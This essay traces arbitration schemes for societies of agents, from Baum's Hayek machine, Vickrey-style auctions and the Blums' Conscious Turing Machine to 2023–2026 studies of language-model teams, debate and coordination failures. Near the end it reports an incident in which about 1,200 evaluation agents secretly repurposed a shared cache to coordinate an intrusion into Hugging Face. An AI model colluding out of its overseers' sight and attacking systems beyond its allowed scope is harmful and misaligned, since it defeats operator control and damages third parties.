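Baum tested the machine on copying a stack of simulated coloured blocks by moving one block at a time, which often means taking a stack apart and rebuilding it elsewhere, as in the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The task was much like that of Minsky and Papert's block-copying robot, except that the program did not have to see or grasp the blocks. The 1996 machine started with no knowledge and solved harder blocks problems than any earlier learning program. Baum (1999), in *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents*, reported that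 a later version solved arbitrary blocks problems efficiently. In the 2000 paper, the economy solved almost all random problems with goal stacks 200 blocks high, whereas competing methods managed stacks of at most 8.

These results are strong because the agents began as random code and nobody wrote the plan they ended up following. However, the 1999 machine had the help of rewards for partial success and some simple ready-made features of the blocks. It is also hard to separate the effect of the two rules from that of so much trial and error.

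Hayek's rules also suggest how Minsky's animal would behave. Suppose the designer charges 20 for the walk between the plain and the lake, because walking uses energy. After one bite, thirst is slightly more urgent than hunger, and the right to control the animal may be worth 1 more at the lake than on the plain. An agent that buys the right on the plain, walks the animal to the lake and sells the right there loses 19. Agents that leave too early go broke, and those that survive wait until the difference reaches 20. The charge for the walk therefore sets the margin that Minsky left open. The animal still makes some wasted trips before the agents that leave too early run out of money, and it would go on dithering if wasted walks did not reduce the reward.

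### Paying the second-highest bid

An agent that pays its own bid has a reason to bid low. If a turn is worth 7 to Grasp and its strongest rival bids 3, Grasp does best to bid just over 3. The bid then no longer measures the value of Grasp's move, and a good agent that bids too cautiously can lose to a worse one. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, noted that nobody had proved that bidding schemes like Holland's and Baum's lead a whole society to its best behaviour. They set out to design a scheme with such a proof, and opened their paper with a passage from *The Society of Mind* in which Minsky asks what smaller entities cooperate inside a person's mind.

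They used a *second-price auction*, which the economist William Vickrey had analysed in 1961. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a turn is worth 5 to an agent. If the best rival bid is 3, any bid above 3 wins and costs 3, so lowering the bid to 4 saves nothing. If the best rival bid is 6, the agent can win only by paying 6 for something worth 5. Bidding 5 is therefore at least as good as any other bid, whatever the rivals do.

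In Chang and colleagues' design, every state of the world is a separate auction, and each agent has one action that it performs if it wins. If each agent values winning at exactly the Q-value of its action, calculated for the society as a whole, then every agent bids its Q-value, the highest bidder wins, and the society always takes the best action. No agent needs any information about the others for this to happen.

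The agents start without Q-values and have to get them from the market. The winner of one auction receives any reward from its action, plus the highest bid in the next auction multiplied by a discount factor. Honest bids then equal the values that ordinary Q-learning would reach, even though each agent needs to consider only its own immediate profit.

The guarantee is weaker here because the value of a turn depends on how other agents bid later. Chang and colleagues proved that honest bidding is a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no agent can gain by changing its bid alone. They proved a stronger result for tasks with a fixed number of steps. At the last step a turn is worth only its reward, so honest bidding is best whatever the others do. That settles the value of a turn at the step before, and so on back to the first step.

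There can also be bad equilibria. Suppose a turn is worth 1 to one agent and 2 to another, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. The first wins, pays nothing and gains 1. The second could win only by paying 100 for a turn worth 2 to it, so neither has a reason to change its bid, and the worse agent keeps control.

Second prices also break Baum's rule that money is conserved. The seller receives the highest bid but the buyer pays only the second-highest, so the sale creates money whenever the two bids differ. An agent can bid far more than a turn is worth without having to pay that much, and earlier agents then compete to sell to it. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble. As a remedy, they give every agent a *clone* that performs the same action. A turn is worth the same to both, so when both bid that value, the two highest bids are equal and the buyer pays what the seller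 receives. The clone also makes it risky to bid 100 for something worth 1, since the clone may bid nearly as much and so raise the second price.

In the experiments, each agent was a small neural network that chose its bids partly at random, so even clones seldom bid exactly the same amount. Chang and colleagues therefore compared three payment rules on a chain of six states. The society started at one end and received a reward of 0.8 if it reached the other within 20 steps.

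| Payment rule | Seller receives | Buyer pays | Bids without clones | Bids with clones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bucket brigade | Highest bid | Highest bid | Close to zero | The reward spreads back along the chain |
| Plain second price | Highest bid | Second-highest bid | A bubble, with the agent for going the wrong way bidding more | A bubble again |
| Second price both ways | Second-highest bid | Second-highest bid | Close to zero | Closest to the true Q-values |

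No society without clones found the best route. With clones, the rule in the last row learned that route from the least experience. The results fit Baum's claim that conserving money matters, because with clones both rules that conserve it worked, while the rule that creates money still produced bubbles.

Two larger tests used that rule. In one, the agents chose among ready-trained skills for opening a door and reaching a green or a blue goal. When the reward moved from green to blue, the society adapted much faster than a single learner choosing among the same skills. Chang and colleagues suggest that changing one agent's bids disturbs the others less than retraining part of one large network, but they call the evidence only suggestive. In the other, the agents turned and shifted images of handwritten digits so that a fixed program could read them, and succeeded about 93 per cent of the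 time. Each result comes from three runs on a small problem. The theorem shows that a good equilibrium exists, and learners came close to it in the experiments, but neither guarantees that a society will always reach it.

Suppose the hungry and thirsty animal on the plain can still use three bites of food and four sips of water, each worth 1. One agent, Walk, makes the whole five-step journey to the lake, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the animal finishes eating before it leaves, the total value is 4.19. If it leaves now, drinks, and comes back for the rest of the food, the total is 2.65. Eat therefore bids 4.19 and wins the auction over Walk, which bids 2.65. The animal stays to finish eating, although it has more sips to take than bites, and so makes one journey instead of several.

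The auction can also respond to an emergency, since it is held again at every step. When a predator appears, staying to eat leads to a much worse future, so Eat's bid collapses at once. The auction avoids dithering and runs often enough to deal with danger, though Minsky had assumed that a marketplace must fail at one or the other. It doesn't dither because the bids take the future into account, while Minsky's urgencies described only the present moment. The rules still allow going back and forth. In another of Chang and colleagues' tests, the best behaviour is to alternate between two states for ever. The society with clones learned a better pattern than the one without, which could get stuck in a single state.

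The auction requires a single reward for the whole creature. In W-learning, each agent had its own reward and bid its losses without paying anything. In the auction, agents seek only money, all of which comes from one source that a designer controls. The common currency also avoids the difficulty in Arrow's theorem by putting every agent's values on one scale. Agents by different authors could take part, because exaggerated bids cost money, but somebody still has to decide how much a bite of food is worth compared with a sip of water.

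### A lottery for the stage

Manuel Blum, one of the founders of computational complexity theory, wrote his doctoral thesis under Minsky. He and the mathematician Lenore Blum designed the *Conscious Turing Machine*, which they defined in *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Consciousness* (Blum and Blum, 2020). The machine formalises a theory by the neuroscientist Bernard Baars, who compared the mind to a theatre. The audience is a large group of unconscious processors, and a thought becomes conscious when it reaches the stage, from which the whole audience receives it.

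The stage in the Blums' machine holds one message at a time. At every clock tick, each of some ten million processors submits a short message with a weight, the processor's own estimate of how much the message matters. A knockout tournament then picks the message that the machine will broadcast. The Blums also argue that such a machine would feel conscious, but the tournament does not depend on that claim.

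Messages compete in pairs. If their weights are *a* and *b*, a device the Blums call a coin-flip neuron passes the first with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*) and otherwise passes the second. The winner carries the sum *a* + *b* into the next round.

In a tournament between four messages with weights 1, 2, 3 and 4, the first match is 1 against 2 and the second is 3 against 4. The message with weight 1 wins its match with probability 1/3 and enters the final with a combined weight of 3. The other finalist has a combined weight of 7, whichever message it is, so the message with weight 1 wins the final with probability 3/10. Its overall chance is 1/3 × 3/10 = 0.1. The chances for the messages with weights 2, 3 and 4 are 2/3 × 3/10 = 0.2, 3/7 × 7/10 = 0.3 and 4/7 × 7/10 = 0.4, so each message's chance of winning is proportional to its weight.

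Blum and Blum call the general theorem self-evident from an example like this one. To prove it, suppose every message wins its half of the draw with probability proportional to its weight. A message of weight *w*, in a half whose weights add up to *L*, wins that half with probability *w*/*L*. If the other half adds up to *R*, the message then wins the final with probability *L*/(*L* + *R*). Multiplying the two gives *w*/(*L* + *R*), its share of the whole. The rule is true for a single match, so it is true for draws of four, eight and any larger size, however the messages are seated.

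The tournament's fairness depends on each winner carrying forward the sum of both competitors' weights. Blum and Blum (2021), in *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective*, show what happens if each winner carries only its own weight. Suppose there are eight messages, five equally heavy and three negligible, with four of the heavy ones in the same half of the draw. The fifth heavy message faces only negligible ones before the final, so it wins the tournament half the time, while the other four each win an eighth of the time, instead of the fair share of one in five.

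Randomness matters too, because if the heavier side always won, the result could depend on the order of the messages. With weights of 3, 3, 1 and 4 in that order, the first message would win if it also won its tie with the second, because the first pair's combined weight is 6 and the second pair's is 5. If the second and third messages changed places, the message with weight 4 would win, because its pair would have a combined weight of 7 against 4.

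The tournament needs one fewer comparing device than there are messages, so 100 agents need 99, whereas full mutual inhibition needs 9,900 connections. But the tournament is slower than a direct broadcast. With ten million processors, matches between pairs and ten ticks a second, a message takes about 2.4 seconds to reach the whole audience.

### The lottery against the lock-out

In Minsky's cross-exclusion, a hunger of 50 locks out a thirst of 49. In the lottery, hunger wins the stage about 50.5 per cent of the time and thirst the other 49.5 per cent. The Blums count this as a strength because people are usually aware of background matters as well as the main one, and because a weak message always gets through eventually. A message with a tenth of the total weight waits ten ticks on average. This is one of the few provable guarantees that any of these designs gives its weaker agents, whereas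 a loser under cross-exclusion may wait for ever.

As a way to steer an animal, however, the lottery would be worse than the marketplace Minsky rejected. If whatever was on stage controlled the legs, the animal would change direction about five times a second and might never reach the plain. The Blums avoid this by having certain processors send commands directly to the muscles, so a practised walk can continue while something else is on stage. The lottery therefore decides what the whole machine attends to, but it does not solve the animal's problem of which of two processors moves a leg.

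A processor can still come to dominate the stage. In the Blums' example, a processor that handles meditation raises the weight of its messages with practice, and its broadcasts lead the other processors to lower theirs, until it holds the stage most of the time. This is a slow, learned form of cross-exclusion in which the dominant processor weakens the others but never shuts them out.

Processors give up nothing to get on stage, so their weights need some other check, and each processor learns to correct its own. In the 2020 version, when a processor learns that a message on stage was wrong and its own was right, it multiplies its future weights by 3/2. If its own message was also wrong, it multiplies them by 1/2. This works for questions with an answer, such as the name of someone at a party. It is less clear how it would work when hunger competes with thirst, since neither is mistaken.

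The lottery also handles emergencies badly when there are many processors. If ten million processors each submitted a message of weight 1, a pain message with a weight of 1,000 would reach the stage about once every 17 minutes. It would need a weight of 90 million to hold the stage for nine ticks in ten. The Blums add an *interrupt*, which makes every processor put its work aside and attend to any message that reaches the stage with an intensity above a fixed level. But a message's intensity on stage is the sum carried up through the tournament, so it is the same whichever message wins. If a message about the weather won the tenth tick, it would arrive with an intensity of 100 million and interrupt every processor too. Minsky's complaint that a total hides what went into it applies here. The machine could avoid the problem by testing the message's original weight, which the message also carries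 to the stage.

The papers give little sign that the design came from *The Society of Mind*. The only work by Minsky cited in the 2020 paper is his 1967 textbook on computation, for a small Turing machine. The 2021 paper cites none, though a biographical note names him as Manuel Blum's thesis adviser. The Blums credit Baars and the earlier models of the mind he drew on, by Newell, Simon and others at Carnegie Mellon University. Their processors are also much more powerful than Minsky's agents, and could include a whole search engine. The processors communicate in a shared inner language called Brainish. Minsky and Papert thought agents were too simple for that kind of communication.

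In 2021 the Blums had no working implementation, although a colleague was writing one. In *AI Consciousness is Inevitable* (2024), they keep the tournament and still have no central executive, which serves as the stage manager in other workspace theories. They describe the machine as "clearly buildable" and the paper as an outline for a book planned for 2026.

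## Societies made of language models, 2023 to 2026

In May 2023 two groups of researchers revived Minsky's phrase for a new kind of system, in which several language models work on a problem by sending one another sentences. A language model is a neural network that has learned to continue text, and by 2023 the best ones could answer questions and follow instructions in ordinary English. Researchers usually call each model an agent, but Minsky's agents each do one small job and have no intelligence, so "member" is a less confusing word for a language model.

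In *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind* (2023), Zhuge, Liu and colleagues linked language models to networks that describe images. They credited Minsky's book and a 2015 proposal by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which one network learns to extract useful knowledge from another by sending it queries. Because the members communicated in English, the researchers could add or replace one without redesigning the connections. Minsky and Papert had ruled out such messages in the 1970s as too hard for simple agents. Language models could use them, but only because each member was far more capable than one of Minsky's agents.

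### Kings and voters

Zhuge and colleagues compared two arbitration rules on multiple-choice questions about pictures. Under the first, which they call a monarchy, one language model writes a question about the picture and three image models answer it. The language model uses their answers to write another question, and after a fixed number of rounds it summarises the exchange. A second language model, the leader, then picks the final answer. This society answered 67.4 per cent of the questions correctly, against 60.3 per cent for the best single model in the comparison. Under the second rule, a democracy, the members saw one another's answers and voted, and the society did worse. Zhuge and colleagues suspected that the image models were too weak at language to vote well.

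On another task, four language models each read a different part of the narration of a long video and discussed a question about it. A majority vote among the four did better than a fifth model that summarised their discussion and decided alone. Neither rule is better in general, and two tasks are too few to tell what determines which one works better.

The largest society built by Zhuge and colleagues had 129 members and wrote prompts for an image generator. Twenty-six "artists", each made of three language models, proposed prompts in different styles, and 50 "critics" playing people such as lawyers voted for the best. The critics do part of a suppressor's job, because they reject proposals before the generator acts on them, but they cannot veto one. If each critic has one vote, a proposal can win with only three, since the other 25 may have two or fewer each. Zhuge and colleagues judged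 the results mainly by looking at examples, so this society shows only that so many members can work together.

They also proposed, but did not build, an "economy of minds" whose members would pay one another for services, disappear if they went bankrupt, and spend some of their wealth on creating new members. Its rules for money are close to those of Baum's Hayek machine, but its contracts would be in English.

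### Debate among copies

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) also took its inspiration from *The Society of Mind*. Several copies of one model answer a question separately. Each copy then reads the others' answers and writes a new one, and this step repeats. The main tests used three copies and two rounds, with 100 problems for each kind of mathematics.

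| Method | Arithmetic, % correct | School maths, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 67.0 | 77.0 |
| One copy that reviews its own answer | 72.1 | 75.0 |
| Three copies, majority vote | 69.0 | 81.0 |
| Three copies, debate | 81.8 | 85.0 |

If the copies made their mistakes independently, at least two of the three would be right about 75 per cent of the time on arithmetic and 87 per cent on school maths. The votes were right less often than that on both. With so few problems the shortfall could be chance, but it would also be expected if copies of one network tend to make the same mistakes. The debate's lead over the vote is large in arithmetic but small enough to be chance in school maths. The debate also generated at least twice as many answers as the vote, so part of its lead may come from the extra computation.

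Later tests were less favourable. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* that Smit and colleagues found debate does not reliably beat methods that use less compute, such as self-consistency, in which one model answers a question several times and the most common answer is chosen. The result depended heavily on the task and the settings. They also cite Gao and colleagues, who found that the benefit of a team shrinks as the underlying model improves.

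A debate has no judge and stops after a set number of rounds. Nothing guarantees that the copies of the model will agree by then, although they almost always did. Du and colleagues found their copies rather "agreeable" and suggested that training on human feedback might be the reason. Prompts that made the copies more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers. Stubbornness sets how much pressure it takes to displace an answer, as does the margin that Minsky left unspecified in cross-exclusion.

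Sometimes every copy started with a wrong answer and the debate still reached the right one, which a vote on their initial answers could not have done. Other debates ended with every copy affirming a wrong answer. The design has no equivalent of Minsky's suppressors to stop this, since each copy both criticises the others and can be persuaded by them.

### Voices inside one model

Many of the strongest models now write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers train these *reasoning models* by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which cites Minsky, argues that a single such model simulates a conversation between several perspectives.

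They collected reasoning on 8,262 problems from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and from the ordinary models most closely related to them. Another model counted four behaviours in each text: asking a question and answering it, shifting to another perspective, conflict between perspectives, and reconciling them. After adjusting for text length, they found that the share of texts containing questions and answers was 35 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for its ordinary relative. The share was 21 points higher for shifts of perspective and 19 points higher for reconciliation. They do not list conflict, the behaviour closest to Minsky's subject, among the significant increases for DeepSeek-R1, but it appeared in 29 points more of QwQ-32B's texts than of its ordinary relative's.

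The judge also estimated how many perspectives each text contained and which words belonged to each. Kim, Lai and colleagues tested the judge on transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed, and it assigned words to the right speaker 82 per cent of the time with two speakers and 69 per cent with four. The judge can therefore separate real speakers fairly well, but this does not show that a model's text has more than one source, since one person who often changes course may read like two people talking.

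The intervention is stronger evidence that the conversational style matters. Kim, Lai and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of simpler features, on a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They picked a feature that is active on words such as "Oh!" when a speaker shows surprise, and added it while the model played Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic on a given set of numbers. Over 1,024 problems, adding the feature raised accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent and increased all four conversational behaviours.

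Subtracting the feature lowered accuracy only to 23.8 per cent, which suggests that the model normally depends little on it to solve Countdown problems. Adding the feature also led the model to check its results against the target nearly six more times per problem. Checking helps in Countdown because wrong answers are easy to recognise. A model that outputs "wait" and checks again may therefore improve without anything like a second perspective, although Kim, Lai and colleagues estimate that only part of the gain came through checking and similar habits.

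In a third experiment, they trained a small model on Countdown with rewards only for correct answers in the right format. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 per cent. Conflicts between perspectives became more common without being rewarded, but reconciliation hardly increased. They take this to mean that the approaches competed instead of combining, which is closer to winner takes all than to blending.

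One network produces every word, so no separate rule arbitrates between the voices. A phrase like "that can't be right" works as a suppressor, since it stops an idea that has already occurred. Training may produce something like censors. Shifts of perspective increased until about step 160 of 250 and then declined, as the model reached answers with fewer of them. The decline would be expected if the model had learned to avoid bad approaches before starting on them, but also if it had only learned to find good approaches sooner.

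### One model against a team

Teams of models often use more computation than a single model, which makes it hard to compare the two fairly. Kim, Gu and colleagues gave both the same prompts, tools and limit on total work. They tested a single model and four kinds of team on six sets of practical tasks, in 260 configurations with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Two of the task sets gave the widest contrast.

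| Team | What settles disagreements | Financial analysis, against one model | Planning in Minecraft, against one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Nothing: a program joins the outputs together | +57% | −70% |
| Centralised | A manager that assigns and checks the work | +81% | −50% |
| Decentralised | Rounds of debate that aim at consensus | +75% | −42% |
| Hybrid | A manager, with some direct discussion | +73% | −39% |

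Financial analysis is easy to divide among a team. One member can study news and regulation, another company filings and a third operations, and a manager can combine their findings. Building something in the computer game Minecraft is harder to divide. A single model made a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe and placing six blocks. A managed team assigned one member to look up the recipe and another to check the supplies, which every member could already see, and only the third member did any necessary work.

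Across all six sets of tasks, the teams did 0.3 per cent worse on average than a single model, though results varied very widely. Teams tended to stop helping once a single model could do more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. If that threshold holds, teams will be worthwhile on fewer of today's tasks as models improve, though people will also attempt harder ones. The study's models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are more than a year old, and two of the task sets had only 20 problems.

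The centralised manager is the clearest suppressor in these teams, because it can reject a member's mistake before it reaches the final answer. Measured by the extra work that coordination failures cause, errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams but only 4.4-fold under a manager. However, the teams' failure rate on tasks was only 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single model. Kim, Gu and colleagues also found that the growth of errors no longer predicted performance once they accounted for efficiency and overhead. The evidence that a manager helps by catching errors is therefore weaker than the 17.2 and 4.4 figures suggest.

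Teams also use more tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. The hybrid team needed about six times as many to match a single model's performance. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams of models built web applications, and token use per member was lowest with about eight members and rose in larger teams.

### Facts in separate hands

Using a team of models makes more sense when no single member can hold all the information. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) split the data for 30 computing tasks equally among 2 to 100 copies of a model. Each copy had to submit the full answer and could choose which others to contact. The easiest tasks, such as finding the largest number, need only one copy to collect everyone's results. The hardest, such as sorting a list, may need every copy to get information from every other.

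The teams organised themselves well but made poor use of what they learned. When the task was to find the largest number, members sent nearly everything to one member, which is the best arrangement. But even the strongest of the three models, DeepSeek-V3.1, succeeded only 36.9 per cent of the time overall. Splitting the data caused much of the failure. On the hardest tasks, a single copy of another model, GPT-OSS-120B, succeeded 60 per cent of the time with all the data, but ten copies with a tenth each succeeded 9 per cent of the time. Teams of 50 never succeeded, while a single copy with all the data succeeded 27 per cent of the time.

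Liu and colleagues sorted the failures into three overlapping kinds. In 37 per cent of the runs they examined, members submitted answers before they had enough information. One had heard from only 28 of 100 members and answered 208 when the right answer was 114. In 30 per cent, members ended with different answers, and in 29 per cent they had all the data but calculated wrongly. One group of 100 finished with 12 different answers, although 86 members agreed. A vote would have produced a single answer, but the group had no rule for resolving disagreements. On the hardest tasks, groups in which one member took the lead and collected the data did worse, because that member had too much to process. Minsky thought that managers would have to work from summaries. This would avoid the overload but lose details needed to sort a list.

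The three models are open-weight systems from 2025, and newer ones have the same difficulty. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built problems from contracts, company filings, medical papers and software, and identified the smallest set of facts each answer needs. To work out a payroll tax, for instance, the team may need to know that one worker received $5,012. Across eight models, success fell by 22.9 percentage points when the researchers divided the facts among a team instead of giving them all to one model. It fell by another 19.9 points when members had to find their facts in documents.

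A coordinator's questions could make a group perform worse. On finance problems, groups whose members spoke in turn scored 17.8 points higher than groups with a coordinator that chose who spoke, when each member held one fact. The gap was 31.4 points when one member held all the facts but one. The coordinator asked narrow questions, so a member with many facts reported only some of them. When Park and colleagues replaced the question with "It is your turn to contribute", the extra disadvantage from dividing the facts unevenly disappeared.

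Park and colleagues also tested what happens when members with nothing useful to add contribute anyway. In one set of tax problems, some members had documents to read but held none of the needed facts. The model that made the final decision was right 21.2 per cent of the time when it saw every member's messages, and 68.9 per cent of the time when the researchers deleted the messages from members without needed facts. A suppressor would also delete messages before the decision, but the researchers knew in advance which members had nothing to contribute. A suppressor inside the team would have to work that out from the messages.

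Training produced better arbitration without anyone specifying it. Park and colleagues trained a small model to act as every member of a team, choosing who spoke next and when to stop, and rewarded it only for the final decision. On new finance problems, in teams larger than most of those it had trained on, its average score rose from 25.5 to 40.8 per cent. They then had the untrained model make final decisions from the trained team's discussions. It scored 56.6 per cent, against 56.8 for the trained model, while both scored about 50 on the untrained team's discussions. Nearly all the gain therefore came from how the members communicated rather than from better final decisions. Papert's principle, that much mental growth consists of new ways to manage existing abilities, predicts this kind of result. Other training transferred less well. A coordinator trained on one type of contract still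 questioned every member when it moved to merger agreements, but the team's score there rose only from 5.1 to 5.6 per cent.

### Members that answer every message

In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) had language models arrange meetings between a professor and students. Each model could see only the calendar of the person it represented. With one professor and one student, both represented by GPT-5.4, runs averaged about 160 messages. The two models usually booked the meeting and then kept thanking and acknowledging each other.

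Minsky's B-brain is meant to stop this kind of loop. A simple program with no knowledge of calendars could have ended the exchange by detecting that the messages were no longer changing anything.

Group meetings were a second problem. In one set of runs, a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually represented the professor, but it held a separate conversation with each teaching assistant and could not combine their replies. It failed in every run with three or more assistants, but when all its conversations shared one memory, it succeeded in 90 per cent of the runs with seven. A common channel for the whole group sharply cut the number of messages, but the members talked over one another because each tried to answer every message. Replies often arrived after the proposals they answered were out of date.

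If all eight language models in a group replied to every message, one message would lead to 7 replies, then 49, then 343, an avalanche of the kind Minsky warned about. A rule that only one member may speak at a time is the equivalent of cross-exclusion in such a group. Chugh and colleagues conclude that groups probably need shared rules about who speaks, when and about what.

They also replaced one teaching assistant with a model that answered promptly but always gave an excuse, and it often prevented the meeting. No rule limited how long the others should keep trying to satisfy it. Minsky's principle of noncompromise would at least have taken the decision away from the group. These members represented people with different interests, though, so the comparison with a single mind is looser than in the other experiments.

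### Ten thousand researchers

Very large teams need a way to divide the work before anyone can merge the results. Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026), in *A Society of Researchers*, describe a team, modelled on human science, in which about ten thousand language-model researchers have taken part. A few hundred "principal investigators" belong to laboratories and compete for computing time. A human "mayor" announces a topic and a budget, and each investigator writes a proposal or declines with reasons. Three judges, also language models, score every proposal separately for method, value and boldness. The best-ranked proposals receive grants. Each winner directs a group of about a hundred, which works through the project in a fixed sequence of stages.

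A panel of judges arbitrates, and the members compete for a fixed supply of computing time. The panel acts as a suppressor because it stops ideas after they occur but before anyone carries them out. Investigators acting as sceptics later try to repeat or refute finished results. They never exchange messages with the investigators whose work they check, which protects them from the agreeableness that Du and colleagues saw in debates. The sceptics are closer to Minsky's correctors, which respond once an action is under way.

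The mayor asked only for better ways to train language models. Several laboratories studied whether to build a large model by enlarging a small trained one, and one reported reaching the same quality with about 30 per cent less computing. Others tested the claim and did not all agree, so the mayor opened a new call to settle it. Continued disagreement does little harm here, because the laboratories do not share one body and can pursue both possibilities. Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared their society with a single planner or an unorganised crowd on the same budget, and its papers have had no outside review, so it is too early to tell whether the institutions help.

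They cite an incident from July 2026 as a reason to design institutions. About 1,200 agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations turned a shared software cache into a message board and used it to coordinate an intrusion into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Within days one agent was assigning tasks to others, and the group had developed conventions for vetoes and for signing messages. Nobody had designed this system of arbitration, and it served ends that the operators did not intend.

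### Is it Minsky's society?

Teams of language models resemble Minsky's society most clearly in how they fail. They get stuck in loops, flood one another with messages, and lose information on the way to a manager. Minsky described such problems in agents too simple to understand anything, and they recur in models that can discuss philosophy. This suggests that the problems come from making many parts produce one result, however capable the parts are. These experiments make Minsky's claim that a mind needs managers and suppressors as well as skills look stronger than it did in 1991, when his reviewers had few running examples to judge it by.

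The main argument against likening these teams to Minsky's society is that each member can already do so much alone. Minsky wanted to explain how intelligence could arise from parts that have none, and one of those parts alone could accomplish almost nothing. A single language model does about as well as a team on average. The teams therefore divide up an intelligence that already exists, and their success or failure is little evidence about where intelligence comes from. Copies of one network also lack the variety that Minsky thought essential. Du and colleagues did test two different models together, but on only 20 school maths problems, of which one model solved 11, the other 14 and the two in debate 17.

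The conflicts are different too. A good argument can settle a disagreement between two members about a sum, because one answer is right, but no argument can settle a conflict between hunger and thirst. None of the teams faces a conflict quite like that. The nearest cases are the professor's limited free time and the researchers' limited computing budget, where members want something they cannot all have.

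Teams of language models have little in common with Builder and Wrecker as Minsky usually described them. They are more like the larger agencies that he thought might bargain over adding one more block for a louder crash, and most like the conversing "sub-persons" in the draft book that he and Papert abandoned in the 1970s. Language models can hold such conversations, but nobody has explained them in terms of simple agents either.

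Features inside a single model may be much closer to the agents in Minsky's 1986 book than the voices a judge can pick out in the text. The surprise feature that Kim, Lai and colleagues switched on does one small job and is active on about one token in 6,000. Adding it made the model use several hundred more of the features connected with personality and areas of expertise, rather as a K-line turns on a set of agents that have no information about one another. But Kim, Lai and colleagues switched the feature on by hand, so their experiment does not show which parts of the model normally activate or inhibit it.
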